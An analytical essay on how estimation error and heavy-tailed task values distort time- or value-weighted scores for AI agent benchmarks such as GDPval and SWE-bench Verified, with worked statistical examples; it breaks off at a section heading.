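Teams that don't record hours often estimate the size of each ticket to plan their work. An evaluator can use these estimates as weights without collecting new data. They work reasonably well for a large set of items if the estimation errors are unrelated to which items the agent completes. If the agent tends to fail the items that people underestimated, its score will be too high.

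### How teams estimate

The most common way to estimate effort is expert judgement, in which someone who knows the code reads the ticket and estimates the hours. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) reports that this was still the dominant method, despite extensive research on formulas that predict effort from a project's size and other features. The formulas don't seem to be more accurate. Jørgensen's earlier review, *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (2007), found that expert judgement was more accurate on average in ten of sixteen studies.

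Many teams estimate as a group. In planning poker, each developer privately picks a numbered card, and everyone reveals their cards at the same time so that nobody can copy the most senior person. They then discuss the differences and usually vote again.

Teams often estimate tickets in story points instead of hours. A story point measures effort relative to the team's other tickets (Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera, 2022). A team might give 2 points to a familiar ticket and 5 to one that looks two and a half times as big. Teams usually choose from a short list such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13.

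A story point doesn't represent a fixed amount of effort, because each team picks its own reference ticket. Commeyne, Abran and Djouab argue in *Effort Estimation with Story Points and COSMIC Function Points* that story points therefore can't be used to compare projects or organizations. They favour a rival measure, but their conclusion follows from how story points are defined.

The number of hours a story point represents need not affect scores within one team, since it cancels out of the formula just as an hourly rate does, but it matters when an evaluator pools teams. Suppose an agent completes 10 points of work from a team whose points take 2 hours each and fails 10 points from a team whose points take 8 hours each. Its score is 50% in points but 20% in hours.

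Story points can also distort the weights because teams choose from a short list of allowed values. Our five tickets took 1, 1, 2, 4 and 32 hours. If a team gave them 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 points, as it might, the agent's score would be 35% instead of 20%. Most of that difference comes from the scale stopping at 13, and rounding alone does less harm. Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), a post on a blog about software engineering data, appears alongside an earlier calculation of the error from rounding. An ideal estimator who knows the exact time but has to round it to between 1 and 5 points is off by 14% to 17% on average.

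Pasuksmit and colleagues also found that teams changed the points on about 10% of the 19,349 work items they studied in seven open-source projects. If a team raised the points after finding a ticket harder than expected, the new value is probably a better weight than the old one, but it isn't comparable with the points on tickets that nobody revised.

### Which errors matter

If a team underestimates every ticket by half, its time-weighted scores are still correct, because only the ratios between weights count.

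Random estimation errors mostly cancel out across many items. Shape of Code's rule of thumb for tasks of a few hours is that 66% of human estimates fall within a factor of two of the actual time and 95% within a factor of four. Both figures fit a bell curve on a log scale with a spread of about 0.7. If an agent completes half of 100 equally long items, errors of this size would typically move its score by about four percentage points, provided they are unrelated to its results. The errors matter more when one large item dominates, as ticket E does.

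Systematic errors in estimates don't shrink as the evaluation set grows. Suppose an agent completes items that a team correctly estimated at 10 hours in total, and fails one that took 20 hours but that the team had estimated at 10. Its time-weighted score is 50%, but it should be 33%, because the agent completed 10 of the 30 hours of work.

To generalize this, call the ratio of completed hours to failed hours the odds, and let b be the overrun on the failed items divided by the overrun on the completed ones. In the example, the failed item took 2 times its estimate and the completed ones took exactly theirs, so b is 2. Then

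true odds = estimated odds ÷ b

A score of 50% has odds of 1, which become 1/2, so the score falls to 33%. With the same b, a score of 90% would fall to 82%.

There are two reasons to expect b to be above 1. First, agents generally do worse on long software tasks, so b rises if people underestimate long items more than short ones. Second, even among items with the same estimate, a serious hidden complication makes a ticket take people longer than they expected, and may well cause the agent to fail.

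In the lognormal example from the section on human hours, an agent with a four-hour horizon completed 78% of the items, which accounted for 32% of the hours. If a task that takes ten times as long gets an estimate only five times as high, weighting by estimates would give the agent a score of 46% instead of 32%. The more similar the estimates are to each other, the closer the score gets to the unweighted 78%.

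### How good are developers' estimates?

Software projects overrun their effort or cost estimates by about 30% on average, and Jørgensen finds little sign of improvement since the 1980s. This average is only weak evidence against using estimates as weights, because if every item overran by 30%, the scores wouldn't change. The overrun also seems to come largely from clients choosing the cheapest bid, which tends to be the most optimistic. Jørgensen reports no tendency to underestimate in-house development, which includes a lab's own tickets, and perhaps even a tendency to overestimate it.

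It matters more whether the same person would give the same ticket the same weight twice. Grimstad and Jørgensen tested this in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*. Seven experienced developers each estimated 60 real change requests for a web-based system, over three sessions about a month apart. Six of the requests appeared twice, hidden among the others.

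When developers estimated the same task twice, the higher estimate exceeded the lower by 71% on average, with a median gap of 50%. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.7. Every developer at least doubled or halved their estimate for one of the six tasks. Estimates for larger tasks were no more consistent, with an average gap of 93% when both estimates were above eight hours.

Grimstad and Jørgensen publish all the estimates, so we can turn them into weights. Suppose an agent completes five of the six tasks and fails the one on which the estimates varied most. Its time-weighted score would depend on which developer supplied the weights, and on which occasion:

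| Developer | Estimates for the failed task | Score from first estimates | Score from second estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 h, then 40 h | 84% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 h, then 15 h | 71% | 68% |
| 3 | 6 h, then 16 h | 74% | 52% |
| 4 | 7 h, then 5.5 h | 77% | 80% |
| 5 | 80 h, then 30 h | 29% | 58% |
| 6 | 40 h, then 40 h | 38% | 50% |
| 7 | 7 h, then 8 h | 86% | 78% |
| Average of all seven | 23.7 h, then 22.1 h | 60% | 63% |

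Some of the variation between developers may be real, since each estimated how long the task would take them personally, but that doesn't explain the variation within each row. Six tasks is also a small sample, and I chose the failed one to make the problem visible. Averaging still works surprisingly well here, and the figures in the last row barely change between the two occasions.

Averaging estimates won't remove a bias that all the estimators share. People who know the budget or the client's expectations unknowingly give estimates that are too close to those numbers, an effect called anchoring. The wording of a request can also bias estimates, such as when it asks how much a "small and simple" project will cost. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite experiments in which irrelevant information strongly affected estimates even though the estimators knew it was irrelevant, and Jørgensen knows of no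 reliable way to undo such effects.

Anchoring could easily cause systematic errors that inflate an agent's score. If a manager titles a ticket "quick fix" and it turns out to need a redesign, the ticket gets too little weight, and the agent has a good chance of failing it.

Estimates can also change the work. Jørgensen warns that a high estimate can make people work more slowly, while a low one can lead them to cut quality. Recorded hours may therefore match an estimate partly because the engineer adjusted the work to fit it.

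### Story points against recorded time

In *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort*, the largest comparison of story points with time, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro studied 37,440 tickets from 37 open-source projects. They calculated three standard correlation measures for each project. On average across the three, the correlation between points and development time was strong in only 7% of the projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%. They also checked whether tickets with more points took proportionately longer, and judged that the estimators got the proportions wrong in 78% of cases.

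For most tickets, the development time was itself an approximation, and the previous section showed how poor such approximations can be. Some of the weak correlation is therefore probably due to errors in the times. But the results were similar for tickets with actual development times, so it is also partly due to the points.

Story points may be more reliable in a small team where everyone knows the work. Shape of Code analysed data from a team of three that estimated in points and recorded its hours. The team's estimates were about as accurate as estimates made in hours at other companies, although its errors were all underestimates. This is only one team, and its stories ranged from one to five points, so the data don't cover the large tickets that matter most for a weighted score.

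### Can a model supply the estimates?

A program that predicted story points from a ticket's text could supply them for tickets that have none. *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (2016) introduced the best-known attempt, later called Deep-SE, using tickets from nine open-source repositories. Deep-SE beat all the simpler methods in its original tests.

The reported results for Deep-SE, a model that predicts story points from a ticket's text, didn't hold up well. *Agile Effort Estimation* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) repeated the tests on the original data and on 31,960 further tickets from 26 projects. Deep-SE was significantly better than one baseline, which always predicts the project's median, in only 8 of 42 cases. Training it on tickets from additional projects didn't help.

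A later model, GPT2SP, was reported to be up to 47% more accurate than Deep-SE, but Tawosi and colleagues found a bug in the code that calculated its errors. After they fixed it, GPT2SP beat the median in 6 of 16 projects, and the difference was statistically significant in 3.

Predicting the median for every ticket gives every ticket the same weight, so the result is the unweighted score. A model that can't clearly beat the median therefore offers evaluators little improvement over counting tickets.

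These models may also be trained to predict the wrong quantity. Shape of Code criticizes researchers for training models on human estimates and then scoring them against those estimates instead of the time the work took. A model that scored perfectly would reproduce all of the team's estimation errors.

Anthropic's test of Claude on 1,000 tickets with tracked times avoids this problem. The developers' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the tracked times, only slightly better than Claude's 0.44. The gap was wider for the logarithms of the times, with correlations of 0.67 for the developers and 0.46 for Claude. The second measure matters more for weights because rank correlation ignores how much longer one ticket takes than another. Ten worked examples in the prompt raised Claude's correlation on this measure to only 0.48. Unlike Claude, the developers knew the codebase, so a newer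 model with access to the code might do considerably better.

Claude's estimates were much more consistent than accurate. On a different set of tasks, its estimates under differently worded prompts correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. Asking the same model several times therefore makes its estimates look more reliable than they are, because it repeats most of its errors.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the transcript study from the previous section, reports a correlation of 0.83 on the log scale between GPT-5's estimates and the 34 human estimates. That looks far better, but GPT-5 could see the code changes, and the human figures weren't tracked times. When several of the staff estimated how much time the coding agent had saved them, every figure was lower than the one derived from GPT-5's estimates. GPT-5's estimates were probably too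 high, partly because the staff specialize in their tasks and would have needed less time than a typical experienced engineer.

### Time bands in SWE-bench Verified

Benchmark builders sometimes ask annotators for a time range instead of a single number. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, sorts its tasks into four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase.

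Kwa and colleagues checked the bands by having contractors do six of the tasks. The two from the one-to-four-hour band took two to three hours. The four from the under-15-minute band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues represented each band by the geometric mean of its limits, which is 3.9 minutes for the shortest band and 120 minutes for the one-to-four-hour band. These values would give a task in the longer band 31 times the weight of one in the shortest. Based on the contractors' average times of about 46 minutes for the shortest band and 132 minutes for the longer one, it should have only about three times the weight.

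An agent that completed ten of the short tasks and failed one of the longer ones would score 25% if the tasks were weighted by the bands and 78% if they were weighted by the contractors' times. Six tasks are too few to show which score is closer to the truth, and the contractors hadn't had the few hours to familiarize themselves that the annotators assumed. But the example shows that the bias can go either way. Here people underestimated the short tasks, so b would be well below 1 and the weighted score would be too low.

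### What METR's developer trial says about estimates

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that developers misjudge how long their work takes. Sixteen experienced contributors to large open-source projects estimated how long 246 of their own tasks would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each task.

Joel Becker, one of the researchers, says in McKenzie's interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that the developers predicted AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer.

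The 19% figure comes largely from times the developers reported after each task, with screen recordings as a check, so it isn't evidence that developers can't tell how long their work takes. They misjudged how those times compared with what the work would have taken without AI. An evaluator should therefore have more confidence in an engineer who says "this took me five hours" than in one who says "this would have taken me ten hours without AI".

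The difference between estimated and actual time matters when engineers used AI on only some of the tickets in a queue. Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours on tickets without AI and estimates that a similar set will take 8 hours with AI, but it actually takes 11.9. An agent that completes only the tickets done without AI would score 56% with the estimates as weights and 46% with the actual times.

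AI tools have changed a lot since early 2025, and the slowdown may well be gone. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

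People's own estimates have risen much faster. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Reported increases in the value of their work were smaller, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

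Nobody can check most of these answers, and some may be right. But the gap between a reported threefold speed-up and the experimental results is a serious problem for weights. If evaluators tripled the hours spent on AI-assisted tickets to estimate the time needed without AI, they might give those tickets more than twice the weight they should.

### How to make estimates more usable

The best remedy is to time some of the items properly. An evaluator should draw separate random samples from the items the agent completed and the ones it failed, because a single sample gives only the average overrun, which cancels out when the score is calculated. Suppose 15 completed items were estimated at 30 hours in total and took 36, while 15 failed items were estimated at 60 hours and took 108. The overruns are 1.2 and 1.8, so their ratio, b, is 1.5, and an estimate-weighted score of 50% should be corrected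 to 40%.

Thirty items are too few to estimate b precisely. If actual times scatter around estimates as widely as Shape of Code's figures suggest, the standard error of b is about 30%. In the example, b could plausibly range from 1.1 to 2, and the corrected score from 33% to 48%. Even so, the corrected range suggests that the original 50% was too high.

The evaluator should also divide total hours by total estimates rather than use the typical ratio per item. The four contractor times on the short SWE-bench tasks have a geometric mean of 33 minutes and an arithmetic mean of 46 minutes. The geometric mean suits a time horizon, but a time-weighted score needs the arithmetic mean because it adds up hours.

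METR's experience shows that it has become difficult to time engineers working without AI. If engineers can choose which tickets to do this way, they will leave out the ones that would take the longest, which carry the most weight. The evaluator therefore has to pick the tickets and probably pay the engineers well for the inconvenience.

Using several estimators is cheaper and reduces random error, as the average row in the table shows. Jørgensen stresses that the estimates should be independent and ideally come from people with different backgrounds. Combining an engineer's estimate with a model's seems more promising than asking either twice, since they probably make different mistakes. Averaging doesn't correct an error that all the estimators share, such as overlooking the same complication.

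I am less convinced by wide size bands, which avoid false precision but don't remove the error. By Shape of Code's figures, about a third of two-hour tasks would get an estimate outside a band of one to four hours. Someone also has to choose a number of hours for each band before adding them up, and the top band has no upper limit. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues assumed a limit of 16 hours, so each task in the top band counts as eight hours. With a limit of 64 hours, each would count as 16. Bands work better if the evaluator reports the success rate for each one and doesn't combine them.

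If timing is impossible, the evaluator can at least report a range. Letting b vary from one half to 2 turns a score of 50% into a range of 33% to 67%, and a score of 20% into 11% to 33%. Past estimation errors are a better basis for these limits than intuition because, according to Jørgensen, experts consistently set their minimum and maximum values too close together.

Ranking two agents on the same items requires fewer reliable estimates, because only the items on which their results differ can affect the order. Items that both agents complete or both fail add the same amount to each score. If two agents attempt 200 tickets and their results differ on 25, an evaluator can time those 25 and use rough estimates, or none, for the rest.

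## How far do a few large tasks decide a value-weighted score?

A bad estimate for one item distorts the score most when that item holds much of the total weight. This is common with money values because they tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large values make up much of the total.

The GDPval benchmark values each task in dollars by multiplying hours by wages. Its 1,320 tasks have a median value of $147, a mean of $391 and a standard deviation of $1,297, according to the summary statistics in *GDPval*. The largest task is worth $32,029, which is 217 times the median, about 6% of the benchmark's $517,000 total, and more than the 330 least valuable tasks combined. The published quartiles imply that the most valuable quarter of the tasks holds at least 63% of the total.

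Changing an agent's result on the largest task would move the unweighted score by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the value-weighted score by 6.2. In the public set of 220 tasks, the largest is worth $4,114, or 4.7 points of the value-weighted score. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points on GDPval's unweighted win rate in April 2026. With dollar weights, a different verdict on the $4,114 task could cancel a lead of that size.

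### Effective sample size

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of completing every item, and its results are independent. Each result then has a variance of p(1 − p). The score multiplies each result by its weight and divides by the total weight, so

variance of the score = p(1 − p) × (w₁² + … + wₙ²) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ)²

With equal weights, this is just p(1 − p) ÷ n. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same variance as the weighted score:

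effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² ÷ (w₁² + … + wₙ²) = n ÷ (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The last step works because the weights sum to n times their mean, and their squares sum to n times (mean² + standard deviation²).

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced this formula in the 1960s, and people also use it to measure other kinds of concentration. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, uses it to show that its 381 tasks are as concentrated as if they were split equally among 13.9 repositories.

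The five tickets in our running example have an effective sample size of 2.4 when weighted by value and 1.5 when weighted by hours. GDPval's full set has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 3.31, so its 1,320 tasks have an effective sample size of about 110. If an agent completes half of the tasks, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) grows from 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points.

The table gives the same calculation for other benchmarks, assuming pass-or-fail grading and a 50% success rate:

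| Benchmark and weight | Items | Effective sample size | Standard error, unweighted | Standard error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, full set, dollars | 1,320 | 110 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GDPval, full set, hours | 1,320 | 144 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| GDPval, public set, dollars | 220 | 67 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| GDPval, public set, hours | 220 | 71 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Remote Labor Index, prices | 240 | about 24 | 3.2 | about 10 |
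| OmegaUse-OfficeVal, prices | 100 | about 55 | 5.0 | about 7 |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal, hours | 100 | about 77 | 5.0 | about 6 |

Mazeika et al. and Zhou et al. report means and medians but no standard deviations, so the last three rows assume lognormal weights, for which 1 + CV² equals (mean/median)². This approximation is rough. For GDPval's dollar values, it would give 187 for the full set and 42 for the public set.

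The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index probably give a less precise value-weighted score than the 100 office tasks, even though there are more than twice as many projects. The office tasks are all fairly small, so no single one affects the score much.

In a heavy-tailed benchmark, the effective sample size can also grow much more slowly than the number of tasks. GDPval's full set has six times as many tasks as the public set, but its effective sample size is only 1.6 times as large. This is partly because one $32,029 task contributes 42% of the sum of squared weights. Without it, the effective sample size would be 168.

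A power law, or Pareto tail, describes this more generally. The share of items larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and a lower tail index α means a heavier tail. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) fits an index of 1.34 to GDPval's task lengths. When α is between 1 and 2, the total weight grows in proportion to the number of tasks n, but the sum of squared weights grows like n^(2/α). The effective sample size therefore grows like n^(2 − 2/α), which at 1.34 is roughly the square root of n. Halving the standard error would then take about 15 times as many tasks, instead of the usual four times.

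### When success depends on value

Kish's formula assumes that success is unrelated to the weights. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, points out that in that case an unweighted estimate would work as well or better. If an agent is equally good at low-value and high-value tasks, the two scores have the same expected value, and the unweighted one has less noise. So an evaluator has a reason to weight by value only when success is related to value, which violates the formula's assumption.

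It is probably false for GDPval, because models win less often on longer tasks, which tend to be worth more. The 4.8 points are therefore only a rough guide.

If a benchmark has 1,000 tasks worth $100 each and ten worth $10,000 each, each group holds half the value. An agent that completes 800 of the small tasks and none of the large ones scores 79% unweighted and 40% weighted by value. Kish's formula gives the weighted score a standard error of 7.8 points.

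The right figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the agent would fail the ten large tasks every time, running the same benchmark again would move the score by only about 0.6 points. Drawing a new set of tasks from the same kind of work could move it much more, because the new set might contain six large tasks or fifteen. An evaluator with item-level results can estimate this second kind of error with

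variance of the score = (w₁²(r₁ − S)² + … + wₙ²(rₙ − S)²) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ)²

where r is the result on each item and S is the weighted score. Here it gives a standard error of 6.4 points. If the agent had completed all ten large tasks instead, its score would be 90% and the standard error only 1.7 points, while Kish's formula would give 4.8.

Neither calculation is reliable with so few large tasks. An agent that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26% on tasks of that size. Since those tasks hold half the value, its true score could be about 13 points higher than its benchmark score.

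Spencer also derived a correction for when the quantity of interest is related to the weights, but it applies to survey totals, where the weights come from unequal chances of selection. Benchmark weights are a property of the items, so the item-level formula is simpler. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* argues more broadly that Kish's measure is informative only under special circumstances, and that Kish knew this.

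### Tasks too large to appear in the sample

Evaluators often estimate uncertainty with a resampling method called the bootstrap. A program draws n tasks at random from a benchmark of n tasks, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling captures some of the influence of a large task. About 37% of the resamples leave out GDPval's $32,029 task, and about 26% include it at least twice. But no resample can contain a task that isn't in the benchmark.

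Suppose that one in 200 of a lab's tickets is a major migration, and that these migrations account for 30% of the total value. A random sample of 100 tickets has a 61% chance of containing none. If the agent completes half of the remaining value but always fails migrations, its true value-weighted score is 35%. A sample without migrations would show about 50%, and if its tickets were similar in size, resampling would put the standard error at about 5 points. That standard error would not reflect the missing migrations, because resampling only draws tickets already in the sample.

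Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that the common bootstrap interval is too narrow in small samples. Formulas that assume a bell curve aren't a safe alternative, since Hesterberg suggests requiring 5,000 observations for them instead of the usual 30. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tested the bootstrap for estimating the probability of events that happen about once in 100,000 times. It worked well when the data followed a bell curve, but with heavy-tailed data the intervals missed the true value far too often unless there were at least ten million observations. A benchmark score is easier to estimate than the probability of a rare event, so those sample sizes don't carry over, but heavy tails cause the same problem.

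Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calculates how much of a distribution typically lies beyond the largest value in a sample. For a Pareto tail, the hidden share of the true mean is on average

hidden share = Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which is about 0.9 here. With Tadepalli's index of 1.34, the hidden share is about 15% for a sample of 1,320 tasks and 23% for 220. An agent that completed half of the visible value but would fail anything larger would have a true score of about 43% or 38%, respectively.

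These figures are quite uncertain. The index of 1.34 is based on two published numbers: a quarter of the tasks take more than 8 hours, and the longest takes 605 hours. The same calculation on the public set gives 1.74, which would lower the hidden share for 1,320 tasks to about 4%. Real task lengths also have an upper limit, since nobody assigns a single task that takes 50 years.

### How skewed is the value of research and engineering?

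Long tasks' share of total hours depends on how people divide up work. Tadepalli analysed 96 software tasks that METR had timed people on. The 15 that took more than four hours accounted for 74% of the total hours. In METR's 2025 developer trial, 21 of the 246 issues took more than four hours, and they accounted for 32% of the total. METR had asked those developers to provide issues of at most two hours and to split longer ones. A lab that divides its work into small tickets would presumably also find that long tasks take up a smaller share of its hours.

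The value of research ideas looks more concentrated. Tadepalli cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A few changes whose benefit grows with computing power produced a 2,700-fold gain, and the rest combined produced a 2.6-fold gain. Because these gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the few changes account for about 89% of the total. Patent values are also known to be very skewed, with most patents worth little.

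This skew does not apply directly to tickets, because all the tickets that produced a new model architecture share credit for its gain. A ticket that speeds up the test suite may help with a hundred ideas, most of which fail.

The skew also depends on when someone assigns the values. Suppose a team tries 100 ideas that look equally promising, and one turns out to be worth $10 million while the rest are worth nothing. Before the experiments, each idea has an expected value of $100,000, so all 100 get the same weight and the effective sample size is 100. Afterwards, one experiment has all the value and the effective sample size is 1. An agent that ran every experiment correctly except the $10 million one would score 99% with the weights set beforehand and 0% with the weights set afterwards.

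The values assigned beforehand seem fairer for judging an agent that only runs experiments chosen by someone else, because nobody could have known which experiment needed special care. They are less useful for judging an agent that chooses the experiments, because weights based on the team's expectations can't give it the credit it should get for recognizing better ideas than the team did.

Some engineering tickets have a large, foreseeable value, such as a fix for a fault that has stopped a training run. The value of a lab's tickets is therefore probably heavy-tailed even before the results are known, though less so than the value of research ideas in hindsight. There is no public data on how heavy the tail is.

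### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights. Reducing the weight of GDPval's largest task to $10,000 and leaving the others unchanged would raise the effective sample size from 110 to 164 and lower the standard error at a score of 50% from 4.8 to 3.9 points. Capping also biases the score. An agent that completes half of the other tasks' value and fails the largest task has a true score of 46.9%, but the cap raises it to 49.0%. The combined error from bias and sampling is still slightly smaller with the cap, at 4.4 points.

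That trade gets worse as a benchmark grows, because the random error shrinks but this kind of bias might not. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, similarly object to judging survey weights by Kish's formula, because it measures only the variance the weights add, while their main purpose is to reduce bias. An evaluator who picks the cap with the largest effective sample size will end up with equal weights.

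Logarithmic weights shrink the differences much further. The natural logarithm of 32,029 is 10.4 and that of 147 is 5.0, so GDPval's largest task would count only about twice as much as its median task. The agent's score on the five tickets would be 76%, compared with 80% unweighted and 60% weighted by value.

A bigger problem is that logarithmic weights depend on the unit. If values were measured in cents instead of dollars, the largest GDPval task would count 1.6 times as much as the median one. A task worth less than one unit would also have a negative weight. Square-root weights avoid both problems and would give the agent 66% on the five tickets, but a share of total square-root dollars doesn't correspond to anything a team would want to know.

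An evaluator can divide the items into strata by size, sample from each, and still estimate the value-weighted score. Suppose a team has closed 1,000 tickets: 900 small ones with 20% of the value, 90 medium ones with 30%, and ten large ones with 50%. The evaluator can test only 100. A simple random sample would contain one large ticket on average, but about a third of the time it would contain none. The evaluator could instead test all ten large tickets, 54 medium ones and 36 small ones, then multiply each stratum's success rate by that stratum's share of the value and add the results.

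At a 50% success rate, stratifying reduces the standard error from roughly 25 points to 8. About 90% of the remaining variance comes from the ten large tickets, because they are the only evidence of how the agent would do on similar future projects. The drawbacks are that someone needs at least a rough value for all 1,000 tickets, and that large projects are usually the most expensive to run and grade.

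Oversampling large items works in a similar way, but the evaluator has to correct for it. Haziza and Beaumont explain in *Construction of Weights in Surveys* that each sampled unit starts with a design weight, the inverse of its chance of inclusion. A ticket's total weight is then its value multiplied by its design weight. If the chance of inclusion is proportional to value, every ticket has the same total weight, so the unweighted share of sampled tickets that the agent completes estimates the value-weighted score for the whole queue. An evaluator who also weighted these tickets by value would count the value twice.

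However, this doesn't add any large tasks. In 100 draws of this kind from GDPval, the $32,029 task would come up about six times. Running it six times would show how reliably the agent does that task, but not how well it would do on other tasks of the same size.

Splitting a large project into smaller tickets also makes the score look more precise than it is. If an evaluator splits one project into 15 equal parts, Kish's formula counts them as 15 independent tasks. But an agent that misunderstands the project will probably fail many of the parts. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the 15 parts provide only about as much information as two independent tasks (15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). The parts may also be easier than the project, particularly if each one starts from a correct version of the previous part.

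*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) changes the weights of benchmark tasks to see whether one agent design still beats another. To guard against both problems, it treats all outcomes from the same task as one cluster and checks the effective sample size so that a few tasks can't dominate the comparison.

Evaluators can also report scores under several weightings. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 tasks at three levels, ranks agents under alternative weights. Its main ranking correlated at 0.94 with a ranking that counted every task equally, and at 0.96 with one that gave the top level 60% of the weight. Kimi K3 came first in both alternative rankings. But each top-level task had only 1% of the weight even when the top level had 60%, so this is weak evidence that rankings would stay similar under dollar weights.

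Adding the share of the weight held by the largest few items is more informative. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) calculated this share for SWE-fficiency, which has 498 tasks and no prices. Its score is a harmonic mean of speedup ratios, so the tasks on which an agent does worst get the most weight. An agent's ten worst tasks held between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, depending on the submission, and a single task held 33.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Readers can tell from these figures that a difference in rank may come from a handful of failures.

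### The case against a stable score

Capping weights or making them logarithmic can understate how much the largest tasks matter. If one project really holds 40% of a team's value, an agent's success or failure on it should decide 40% of the score. A capped score would be steadier, but only because it leaves out much of what the team cares about. The uncapped score's large standard error is also useful, because it shows how little evidence the team has about its most valuable work.

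This is a good argument against treating the capped score as the target, but it assumes that the large values are correct. The largest recorded value in a set is the most likely to be too high, because an item can rank first either because it was very valuable or because someone overestimated it.

GDPval's largest task value, $32,029, depends on an estimate that the task takes 605 hours. Suppose that true values are lognormal and that errors in such estimates have a spread of 0.7 on the log scale, as in the previous section's rule of thumb for software estimates. The best guess for the task's value would then be about $10,000. The real error could be smaller, because other professionals checked GDPval's times. But if the spread is close to 0.7, a cap at $10,000 corrects a likely overestimate and doesn't hide a real concentration of value.

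An evaluator can often find out which it is, because there are so few large tickets. Checking the recorded hours and value of the ten largest takes far less work than checking all 1,000, and running the agent several times on each of the ten would show whether its successes were luck. If the recorded values are accurate, the evaluator should leave them uncapped and list the agent's result on each large ticket beside the score.

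## What is an hour of engineering at a frontier AI lab worth?

To check the value of its largest tickets, a lab has to put a price on the engineering time in them. The usual method is to divide the cost of salary, equity and overhead by hours worked. The alternative is to estimate compute-leveraged value, which is what an engineer adds in an hour by directing, speeding up or unblocking the use of computing power. Frontier labs spend more on computing power than on staff, so the second method can give a much higher figure.

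### One fault, two prices

Suppose an engineer costs a lab $300 an hour, and a network fault stops a training run and idles 4,000 accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. The lab pays $2.50 an hour for each accelerator, so each hour of delay costs $10,000. Project managers call this the cost of delay, the value a team loses for each unit of time a result is late.

Suppose the engineer fixes the fault in an hour, and the run would otherwise have stayed down for an hour longer. The fix is worth $300 under a pay-based weight, the same as any other hour of the engineer's time. Under a delay-based weight it is worth $10,000, or 33 times as much.

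Suppose an evaluation contains the fix and nine ordinary one-hour tickets worth $300 each. An agent that completes the nine tickets but fails the fix scores 90% with pay-based weights and 21% with delay-based weights.

Most of the uncertainty is about what would have happened without the engineer. If a colleague on call would have fixed the fault just as fast, the engineer saved only an hour of the colleague's time, worth $300. If nobody else could have fixed it for another 12 hours, the engineer saved $120,000. The lab would record the same one-hour outage in both cases.

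The $2.50 rate is only a rough guide to the loss, too. A lab that rents chips on a long contract pays for them whether or not they run, so its loss is the work they would have done. That loss is smaller if another team can use the idle chips, and could be much larger if the fault postpones a product launch. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which is about $7.7 million an hour. If a new model would raise that by 1%, each hour's delay to its launch would cost about $77,000 in revenue.

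An hour can also have a high compute-leveraged value without an emergency. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours on a change that cuts a job's computing needs by 2%, and the job would otherwise have kept the same 4,000 accelerators busy for 90 days. The change saves about $432,000, or $10,800 per hour of work, slightly more than the emergency fix.

The value of directing computing power is harder to estimate. A researcher who launches a $50,000 experiment adds only the difference between its value and that of the experiment someone else would have run on the same chips. If the first experiment is worth what it costs and the next one in the queue would have been 90% as useful, the choice added $5,000.

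### What a lab pays for an hour

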